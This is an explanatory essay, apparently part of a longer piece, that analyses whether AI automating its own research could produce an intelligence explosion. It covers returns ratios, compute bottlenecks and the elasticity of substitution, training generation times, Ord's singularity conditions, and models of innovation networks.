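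Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives a returns ratio, which must be above 1 for the condition to hold. The ratio for efficiency is the 1.07 from before. To estimate the ratio for capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which grows at a continuous rate of 1.93 a year, and attributes 46 percent of that growth to software instead of computing power. Tasks in METR's set become rarer with length, fast enough that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Software alone then shrinks the human share by about 69 percent a year. With σ at 0.61, a fall of about 28 percent a year would meet the condition. Comparing the two falls as continuous rates gives a returns ratio of about 3.5, so capability seems to be improving much faster than the condition requires.

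The evidence about long tasks is thin, because only 15 of the 96 tasks that METR timed people on took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real research. If Tadepalli includes tasks down to one hour in the estimate, each doubling automates only about 30 percent of the remaining work, and the ratio for capability falls to about 1.4, still above 1.

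Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. The capability condition held in 85 percent and the efficiency condition in 56 percent. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 percent. Tadepalli does not present the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the input ranges reflect only what researchers have published. The finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck is more robust, since it does not depend on exactly where either ratio falls relative to 1. It also helps in deciding what to measure. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

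This model counts doing a task better as a gain in efficiency, even if no person could do it as well at any price. An AI system that was far better than the best human researchers at judging which experiments to run would count as very efficient, but the falling price of reaching a fixed test score might not reveal it. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out an explosion driven by such superhuman judgement. The model also assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it doesn't suit research that AI has completely automated.

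### How far past returns can predict future ones

Chalmers supports his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to a computer when an average person would have produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that the example covers only a single point in the field's history, at the beginning, when the easy discoveries were still available.

The same objection applies less strongly to the returns ratio, because the estimates cover longer periods. Between 2012 and 2022 the efficiency of image recognition doubled about every nine months, a roughly 10,000-fold improvement. A further thousandfold improvement would not be an unusually long extrapolation from that record. But a forecast that uses the past ratio still holds the returns to research fixed, much as the 1960 population forecast held the strength of its feedback fixed.

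Suppose the ratio falls by 0.1 with every tenfold improvement in software. It would then fall by 0.4 over the image-recognition record, which would be very hard to detect when the estimate of the average ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. If the ratio were 1.4 when AI took over the research, progress would continue to accelerate until software had improved another 10,000-fold. If it were 1.07, the acceleration would end after a fivefold improvement. Forethought concludes that because the ratio has to fall eventually, the sooner AI automates its own research, the more likely it is that the ratio will still be above 1.

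Automation would also change the size of the research workforce much more than any past change on record. Trammell points out that the past ratio is therefore better evidence against an explosion than for one. If software has improved more slowly than research effort has grown, an explosion with chips held fixed cannot happen in his model. If it has improved faster, the result still depends on whether a far larger workforce can divide up the research usefully, and the growth of human research teams is weak evidence of whether it can.

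*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes more generally that returns over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without assuming a particular equation. Whether a curve goes to infinity depends on the returns at every level of A, and weak returns in one range can give way to strong ones later, or the reverse. The paper still treats a measured ratio above 1 as evidence for an explosion and a ratio below 1 as evidence against it. It also recommends checking whether returns have been rising or falling. This is difficult for AI software because researchers' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so a steady ratio could hide a decline that was offset by more chips.

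## Computing power as the input that better software does not supply

In the equation for the software loop, chips only run AI researchers, but AI research also needs chips for experiments. If a hundred times as many researchers share the same chips for experiments, each can run a hundredth as many as before, and progress may speed up by far less than a hundredfold.

A forecast of a software intelligence explosion reasonably holds the stock of chips fixed to find out what better software could do alone. But if the equation leaves an input out instead of holding it fixed, a shortage of that input can never slow anything down. Tadepalli leaves out experiments, and warns that the model therefore can't show when a lack of computing power for them would prevent an explosion.

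### What AI companies spend on experiments

Nobody can reliably predict by reasoning alone whether a change to a neural network will make it learn better. Developers train small models with and without the change, try the promising changes on larger models, and only then start the expensive run that produces the finished system. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of that went to the final training runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models that the companies never released.

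Heavy spending doesn't prove that experiments are essential, though. When chips are cheap and good researchers are scarce, a company will use chips freely even where careful thought could replace them. The forecast depends on how well labour could replace computing power if labour became abundant.

### What a hundredfold increase in labour buys

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity production function:

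F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, which replaces L in the ideas equation. K is the computing power used for experiments, whereas C is the computing power that runs AI researchers. The constant γ (gamma), which is between 0 and 1, sets the weight of computing power. Doubling both inputs doubles F.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace computing power. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ percent more computing power per researcher. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). In Tadepalli's model, σ describes substitution between research tasks, so its value of 0.61 doesn't apply here.

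Suppose that γ is ½ and that both inputs start at 1. Labour then rises to 100 while computing power stays at 1.

- If σ is ½, then ρ is −1 and F = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100) = 1.98. A hundred times as much labour doesn't quite double the research effort.
- If σ is 1, then F = √100 = 10.
- If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and F = (0.5 + 0.5 × √100)², or about 30.

The table adds two more values of σ and a millionfold increase in labour.

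| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.04 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 250,500 | none |

When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort above a certain ceiling. But for a hundredfold increase in labour, a σ of 0.9 gives similar results to a σ of 1, and the ceiling matters only for much larger increases.

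### The conditions for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into the ideas equation. As in the simple loop, they assume that AI systems can do everything a human researcher does and that only the software improves. Whitfill and Wu write φ for 1 − β, and in terms of β their conditions for explosive growth are:

- σ above 1: λ > β
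- σ equal to 1: (1 − γ)λ > β
- σ below 1: β < 0

With σ above 1, more labour can eventually substitute for more computing power, and the condition is the same as in the simple loop. With σ equal to 1, a 1 percent increase in labour raises research effort by only 1 − γ percent, so the returns ratio λ/β must exceed 1/(1 − γ). With σ below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, because a fixed staff of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

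Even the middle case requires a high returns ratio. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of what AI companies spend on research. In a competitive market, this share should equal γ. The returns ratio then has to be above 3 instead of 1, and all of their central estimates are below 3. Their estimate of 1.9 for language models, for example, would have the same effect as 0.6 in the simple loop.

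These are conditions for growth that accelerates without end, but an acceleration that eventually stops could still be very large. Its size depends heavily on how far σ is below 1. Suppose the returns ratio is 3 and γ is ½. If σ is 0.9, progress keeps accelerating until research labour has grown 512-fold. If σ is 0.7, the acceleration ends once research labour has grown fivefold, and if σ is ½, once it has doubled.

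### Two estimates from the same four companies

Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from how AI companies responded. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They report 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Some of the wages come from company accounts and the rest from job postings, salary websites and similar sources. The price of computing power is the rental price of the chips each company probably used.

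The first estimate compares prices with the amount of computing power per employee. It gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing power easily replace each other. The second estimate measures experiments relative to the size of the company's largest models, since a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. It divides research computing power by training computing power to get the number of near-frontier experiments, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

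An example with invented numbers shows how the same data can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth while wages stay the same, and companies respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. They now spend ten times as much on computing power per researcher even though it is cheaper, which implies a σ of 2. But suppose the largest models also now need 1,000 times as much computing power. An experiment at a given fraction of that size then costs 100 times as much money, and each researcher can run only a tenth as many. Companies are spending ten times as much per researcher on experiments even though each one is more expensive, as though they can't do without them, which implies a σ of ½.

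The disagreement is therefore about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Prices and staff numbers are not enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu say they don't know which version is right. They think the data for the first version are better, but point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the result, and it does.

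The estimates also vary with the choice of data.

| Data used | σ with raw computing power | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of 1, where research effort has a ceiling. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could be slightly above 1. The values in the second column stay near or below zero, but they are less reassuring because they depend on an assumption. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company in every year used one third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the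 calculation can't be used to measure how companies changed it.

Denain and Wu's figures suggest that the ratio itself is wrong, since companies spent several times as much on other research computing as on final training runs. The error would not affect either estimate of σ if it were the same everywhere, but it could distort both if the ratio changed as the companies grew. Nobody has published the figures needed to check whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right to me.

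### Better software also makes experiments cheaper

Before these estimates, sceptics relied on figures from other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds to an argument by Epoch AI, which cited an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. If both inputs to research had equal weight, that value would limit research to about five times its present speed. Economists' estimates of σ for various industries range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the limit between about 2 and 100 times the present speed.

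Forethought objects that researchers need experiments, not computing power as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. So a sceptic also makes a static forecast if they assume that better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments.

This objection changes the condition for acceleration. If doubling A doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, then F also doubles, whatever the value of σ, and the condition is again λ > β. But training models and running them may not become more efficient at the same rate. Most experiments involve training models, while the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently they run. If a 1 percent improvement in software makes experiments only half a percent more efficient, and σ is below 1, experiments become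 the bottleneck and the condition is λ/2 > β.

The objection also fails if experiments have to be near the frontier. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but companies also use it to train more capable frontier models. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, these effects cancel out and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same.

Forethought replies that the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If such experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly over that period, but they didn't. This is good evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck, because growing research staffs could have made up for part of the loss. Larger training runs may also have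 made the algorithms look better than they would have on a fixed stock of chips.

### Smaller and better experiments

Abundant labour could get more out of each experiment. AI researchers could design tests more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and optimise the code so that each test needs less computing power. They could also test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate. If a model a thousandth of the size gives equally useful results, a company can run a thousand times as many tests.

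Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version and show that a one-time gain of this kind doesn't affect their conditions. Research gets faster, but the number of experiments still doesn't grow with the software, so it limits progress again, though at a faster pace. To remove this limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models. They might, but nobody knows how much better they can get.

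Forethought also doubts that estimates of σ from ordinary industries apply to an intelligence explosion at all. Economists typically estimate σ where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also describe the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. This is a reason to distrust any precise ceiling, and equally to distrust the estimate of 2.58 that favours an explosion.

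There is some reason to think that estimates of σ are too low for AI research. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because companies need time to find production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. For example, a factory can't use a sudden influx of workers well until somebody has redesigned it. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their own work in days or weeks.

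Forethought chooses a σ between about 0.83 and 1, mostly because lower values imply ceilings on the speed of software progress that it finds implausible. With equal weights, a σ of 0.83 means that even unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about 32-fold. Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These are guesses about a situation nobody has observed, and a sceptic can accept a ceiling of 10.

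Forethought concludes that computing power probably won't stop an explosion in its early stages, but could well do so later. Under the formula, a thousandfold increase in labour speeds up research about 10-fold if σ is 0.83 and 32-fold if σ is 1. For a 100,000-fold increase in labour, the speedups are about 20-fold and 316-fold. Allowing for the bottleneck, Forethought estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone could achieve the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year.

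### Discoveries that small experiments can miss

Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if they identify the same improvements. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested this by training small language models of two sizes with and without several well-known improvements. Some, such as a better way of encoding the position of words, helped at both sizes, and a combination of them reduced the computing power needed by up to a factor of 3.5. But others, known for their benefits in large models, made the smaller of the two sizes worse and made little difference to the larger. A team limited to the smallest models might have rejected them. According to Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, the general pattern in this work is that the algorithms that help most at large scale need the most computing power to find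 and validate.

These may also be the most important algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, a leading earlier design. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of notable models in 2017. Most of the other changes they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than half. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the efficiency gains they reconstructed came from the switch to transformers and a later correction in how developers balance model size against training data.

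However, Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Tests at several small sizes can show that one design gains more from scale than another, even where a test at a single small size could mislead. Abundant AI labour would be well suited to running such tests. But Gundlach and colleagues already knew which design to compare with the LSTM. Researchers looking for a comparable advance would have to run the same tests on many designs that fail.

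Extrapolation can also go wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computing power between model size and training data. Later researchers found that the rule recommended too little data, partly because it was based on models that were too small. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the mistake reduced the computing power needed at 2023 scale by a factor of 3.7. One mistake of this size would not end an intelligence explosion, but AI researchers who never tested their conclusions at full scale could accumulate many of them.

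The counter-reply therefore makes a σ well above 1 hard to believe for research as a whole, but it doesn't show that σ is near zero. Improvements differ in how many large experiments they need. Forethought argues that AI researchers would choose the routes that need the least computing power. That would help only as long as those routes kept producing improvements.

### What would settle the value of σ

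The most direct test would be for an AI company to give its research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and measure what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

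The survey would be cheap, but a doubling is too small to give a good estimate of σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33 percent if σ is ½, by 41 percent if it is 1, and by 46 percent if it is 2. No manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these. With a hundredfold increase, the same values of σ give a 2-fold, 10-fold and 30-fold increase in effort, which would be easy to tell apart. A company could run this experiment by assigning a hundred times as many AI agents to a project, which it can't do with people. The results would apply only to the kinds of research that the agents can already do.

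It would also help if companies published how much computing power they used each year for experiments and for training, because Whitfill and Wu could then replace their assumed ratio with real figures. But even with complete records, researchers could not tell whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. To find out, they would have to develop algorithms on small models only, and then check whether the algorithms work at full scale. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments of this kind but note that the final check takes as much computing power as training a frontier model, so very few organisations could do it.

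## How long one round of improvement takes

Training a frontier model takes months as well as computing power, and the new model can't help with research until training is finished. The equations for the software loop leave out this wait. A company builds a system, then uses it to build the next one, and the time each round takes is called the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord argues that forecasters have neglected this delay, and that no model of an intelligence explosion can reach infinity unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

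### When a smooth curve reaches infinity

Ord begins without rounds, using a general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here f(A) can be any rule for how fast AI improves at each level of A, as long as it stays above zero. A small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), just as a short stretch of road takes its length divided by your speed. Adding up all the stretches from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the total time:

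t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral is finite, the curve goes to infinity at t*. This is the blow-up condition. With f(A) = 0.1A² and a start at A = 1, the integral is 10 years. With f(A) = 0.1A and the same start, the time to reach level A is 10 log A, which grows without limit as A increases, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

The super-exponential rule f(A) = A log A lies between these two. The time to reach level A is log(log A) − log(log A₀), using natural logarithms, which grows very slowly but without limit. Starting from 2 and measuring time in years, A passes 10¹⁰⁰ after 5.8 years and a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros after about 231 years. If the rule is changed to f(A) = A (log A)², A goes from 2 to infinity in 1.44 years.

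Ord thinks the A log A rule is plausible if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number. But the rule holds only under narrow conditions, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily make growth depart from it. He would consider this case minor if rounds took no time.

### Counting in rounds

When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound arrives about a tenth of a second late, so the volume rises in steps. The steps are so short that a smooth equation describes the howl well enough. Rounds of AI development can last months or years, so a smooth equation may not describe AI progress as well.

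Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. The continuous version, dA/dt = A² with one round as the unit of time, reaches infinity at the end of the first round. Counted in rounds, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This growth is extremely fast, but A is still finite after any number of rounds. The same holds for any rule that adds a finite amount each round, because finitely many finite gains add up to a finite total. A mathematical singularity is therefore impossible if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time.

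The remaining possibility is that the rounds keep getting shorter. Let Tₙ be the time that round n takes and ΔAₙ the gain in A from that round. Ord proves that A has a singularity exactly when both of these hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, however many rounds there are. But if the times have a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit before a finite date, and A passes every level by then.

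Meeting one condition by a wide margin can't make up for failing the other. Ord compares two loops to show how sharp the cutoff is. In the first, round n takes 1/n months and multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take just over two months. But there is no singularity, because the total time, 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … months, grows past any limit. In the second loop, round n takes 1/n¹·⁰¹ months and adds only 1/n to A. The total time is about 101 months and the total gain has no limit, so A goes to infinity within that time.

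But one month before that date, A has risen by only about 461. Anyone living through the two loops would find the one without a singularity far more explosive, so whether a curve reaches infinity is a poor guide to how much AI would improve in the next few years.

### What happens when rounds can't get shorter

Suppose A doubles every round, and the first four rounds take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. If the length of each round kept halving, like the doublings in Solomonoff's argument, infinitely many rounds would fit into 24 months. Now suppose no round can take less than one month.

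| Round | Length with a one-month minimum | Month in which it ends | Month in which it ends if rounds keep halving | A at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | 18 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 23.5 | 23.25 | 32 |
| 6 | 1 | 24.5 | 23.63 | 64 |
| 10 | 1 | 28.5 | 23.98 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 1 | 34.5 | 23.9996 | 65,536 |

The two histories are identical for 22.5 months, so nobody could tell from the record of A during that time which one they were in. After that, A grows exponentially in the history with a minimum, doubling every month. The minimum removes the singularity, but A still grows 4,096-fold a year, compared with twofold in the first year.

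This ending depends on the assumption that every round doubles A. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would be linear. If the gains kept getting proportionally larger, growth would remain super-exponential without reaching infinity.

Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply A by 2, 4, 16 and 256. The average doubling time falls from three months to 1.5 months, then to about 23 days and 11 days. A stays finite because the company still completes only four rounds a year, though someone who saw only the doubling times might expect infinitely many doublings within a few months. A doubling time that approaches zero means growth is super-exponential, but we need the generation time to tell whether a singularity is possible.

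### Rounds from seconds to decades

Different parts of AI development have very different generation times. The shortest and longest in this table are Ord's examples. The others come from *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025).

| What improves | Time for one round |
|---|---|
| The scaffold, software around a model that gives it tools and instructions | Seconds |
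| An existing model, through fine-tuning | Much less than three months |
| A leading model trained from scratch | About three months for the training run |
| Chip technology | Many months |
| The number of chip factories | Years |
| The successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades |

Manufacturers can start making chips from a new design within weeks. But at the recent growth rate of chip sales, they would need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist.

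Neither the fastest nor the slowest loops in the table look likely to produce a singularity. An AI agent could redesign its own scaffold repeatedly within minutes, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model inside stays the same. If he's right, this loop fails the condition on gains. Improvements to models and chips could go much further, but each round probably can't shrink towards zero time, so these loops would fail the condition on time.

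The three months for a leading model cover only the training run, not the earlier experiments. After training, weeks or months often pass before the company announces the model, according to Epoch AI. The company may use the model for its own research before then, so public release dates are an unreliable measure of the generation time.

Training runs have also been getting longer, by about 40 percent a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI study of 38 frontier language models. Epoch expects the growth to stop in about 2027, when runs reach roughly nine months. Beyond that length, a company does better to wait for improved chips and algorithms and start a shorter run later.

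However, this limit depends on how fast AI is improving. In a simple model, the best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, so g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithmic efficiency doubled ten times as often, the best length would fall to just over one month. A forecast that keeps today's training times during an intelligence explosion is therefore static too, because it ignores that faster progress shortens training runs, which speeds up growth further. The smooth equation has the opposite problem, since it leaves out a delay that slows growth.

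### Using better software to train faster

Companies can use better algorithms to shorten training. If an algorithm halves the computation that a model needs, the company can train an equally good model in half the time on the same chips. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much progress companies would lose by doing this.

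Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Those five doublings make research twice as fast. With retraining, the company also needs a sixth to make training twice as fast, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer. In an extreme case where the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, retraining raises the number of doublings needed from one to two, which slows acceleration much more.

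That calculation assumes that training runs get shorter gradually as automation advances. Forethought also models a sudden start, in which AI takes over all the research while a training run still takes 100 days. After 60 days, new training is four times as efficient, but the total training behind the AI workforce has grown only 1.6-fold, because the original 100 days still make up most of it. In one version of the model, software goes to infinity after 5 months without retraining and after 16 months with it. With retraining and an initial run of 30 days instead of 100, it takes 10 months.

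These models reach infinity because training in them can get faster without limit. Forethought warns that retraining would be a bigger obstacle if developers couldn't spread the work across enough chips. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum, as in the example with one-month rounds. Both can be right, because retraining can allow a long acceleration and still rule out a singularity.

### From human speed to machine speed

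If each round improves A by a constant factor, Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through four phases. At first people do the research, and growth is exponential at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

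The ceiling could be well below the highest possible intelligence. For example, AI systems might lack training data for skills that people can't put into words, or become so complex that further improvement stalls. But the lack of a singularity would not be very reassuring, because even if automation only made progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring as much progress as humans would make in a decade.

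The second phase could easily look like the approach to a singularity. Ord warns against inferring a singularity from growth of 10, 20 and 30 percent in successive months. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow about 310-fold in the first year but remain finite at every date.

On a hyperbolic curve, like the one for world population, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, so 1 divided by the growth rate falls to zero in a straight line. For growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent, this inverse is 10, 5 and 3.3, so its fall is slowing. For rates of 10, 15 and 30 percent, it is 10, 6.7 and 3.3, a steady fall that would reach zero about a month later, when the growth rate would become infinite. Real measurements of AI progress are noisy enough to hide the difference. Even a perfect fit would not show that the rounds could keep getting shorter,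 so Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

### When improvements arrive at random

A smooth equation gives a single date for a singularity, but discoveries arrive at irregular times. Li and colleagues keep the feedback from the ideas equation and make the timing random. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and the average wait for the next one gets shorter as A rises. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from Chan and colleagues, and set the initial pace at one doubling every 4.5 months. With these values, A goes to infinity after 16.65 months in the smooth equation. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

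Randomness does not change the condition for a singularity (λ/β above 1), but the spread of dates depends heavily on the size of each improvement. The table also shows when an observer could first tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, with a 5 percent chance of error in either direction. All times are averages except the 90 percent range.

| Gain from each improvement | Months to the singularity | 90 percent range | Improvements the observer needs to see | Months until then | Months left |
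|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Twofold | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The date of the singularity is fairly predictable when progress consists of many small improvements, because the random waits between them average out. With a few large improvements, one unusually short or long wait can move the date by months, and the observer has fewer waits to compare. If each improvement is tenfold, the evidence becomes clear about eight days before the singularity, on average.

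These results are a best case, because Li and colleagues assume that the observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows the original pace, and knows how much faster each improvement would make the next one arrive if growth were accelerating. They suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the original pace would need about 59 percent more improvements. People outside an AI company learn of improvements through papers and product releases, often long after the discoveries were made.

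As the singularity gets closer, the uncertainty about its date shrinks only in proportion to the time left. With twofold improvements, the time left averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90 percent range of 2.1 to 7.1 times, however far the process has gone. To have a 95 percent chance of being ready in time, a response that takes twelve months to prepare has to begin while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration starts at 4.5 months, so it would already be too late.

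Uncertainty about the returns ratio, λ/β, matters even more. Li and colleagues use a published estimate that puts the ratio between 0.73 and 2.09 with 90 percent probability, which implies a 74 percent chance that it is above 1. If it is, the median wait in the smooth model is about 17 months, but there is a 15 percent chance of waiting more than five years and a 7 percent chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite because ratios barely above 1 lead to such long waits, even though a singularity is certain in this model whenever the ratio is above 1.

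### What a fixed delay does

In all these calculations, each improvement helps with research as soon as it arrives. Li and colleagues also consider a smooth model in which it helps only after a deployment delay, D:

dA/dt = cA(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

The constants c and k set the overall pace. The difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current level of software, A(t), but research labour depends on the level at an earlier time, A(t − D). If D is three months, the AI systems doing research in any three-month period all use software from before that period. Their labour is therefore finite throughout the period, and A is finite at the end of it. The same holds for every later period, so there is no singularity, however high the returns ratio.

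Growth can still be very fast. With a three-month delay and the same λ and β, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had reached a million by then, it would grow to about a trillion in 6.4 months and about 10²⁴ in another 6.4. Growth remains super-exponential because the larger workforce makes bigger gains in each period, whereas each round in the example with one-month rounds only doubled A.

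The proof doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately, as a better scaffold might. A singularity would then depend on whether those improvements could continue without limit before the model was retrained.

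## How investment and policy respond to AI progress

A model of software that improves software on a fixed stock of chips leaves out how people outside the AI companies react. Investors who see AI making money can pay for more chips and research, which strengthens the feedback loop, so a forecast that omits this will tend to be too slow. Companies and governments that find the pace alarming can slow it down, and leaving that out tends to make a forecast too fast.

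### Research sectors that help one another

The ideas equation describes one technology at a time. In their paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson and colleagues connect several research sectors in a model they call an innovation network. Ideas get harder to find in each sector, but progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For example, better AI software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers, which improve the software. A second loop runs through the economy: better technology raises output, and some of the extra output funds more research. Growth becomes super-exponential if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no sector could overcome them alone.

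A small example with invented numbers shows how the loops add up. The amount of AI research labour depends on the quality of the software, on the computing power that a dollar buys, and on how many dollars people spend. Suppose this labour grows by 1 percent. If AI does a fraction f of the research in some sector, research effort there rises by f percent, and the sector's technology eventually improves by its returns ratio times f percent. If AI also does a fraction a of the work in the wider economy, output rises by a percent, and so does spending on AI if it stays a fixed share of output. Growth accelerates when the original 1 percent leads to more than 1 percent of further growth in AI labour:

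r₁f₁ + r₂f₂ + a > 1

Here r₁ and r₂ are the returns ratios for software and chips, and f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of research that AI does in each.

| Source of further AI labour | Returns ratio | Share done by AI | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better software | 0.8 | 100% | 0.80 |
| Better chips | 5 | 5% | 0.25 |
| Higher output, which pays for more AI | | 5% | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.10 |

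With a returns ratio of 0.8, software could not accelerate by itself. A little automation elsewhere is enough to make acceleration possible, mainly because chip research has had such high returns. The ratio of 5 is close to the estimate for graphics chips.

The calibrated simulation by Davidson and colleagues has a similar design, with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5 percent automated. It reaches a mathematical singularity within six years.

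But passing the threshold doesn't by itself imply a date that close. Suppose that in the invented example λ is 1, AI labour doubles every six months at first, and the sectors start out growing in their long-run proportions. The curve then goes to infinity after about 42 years, or after about five if AI does 20 percent of chip research instead of 5 percent. The six-year figure therefore depends on the whole calibration, and the 5 percent would matter much less in a model with a weaker software loop.

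### When the other 95 percent holds up the rest

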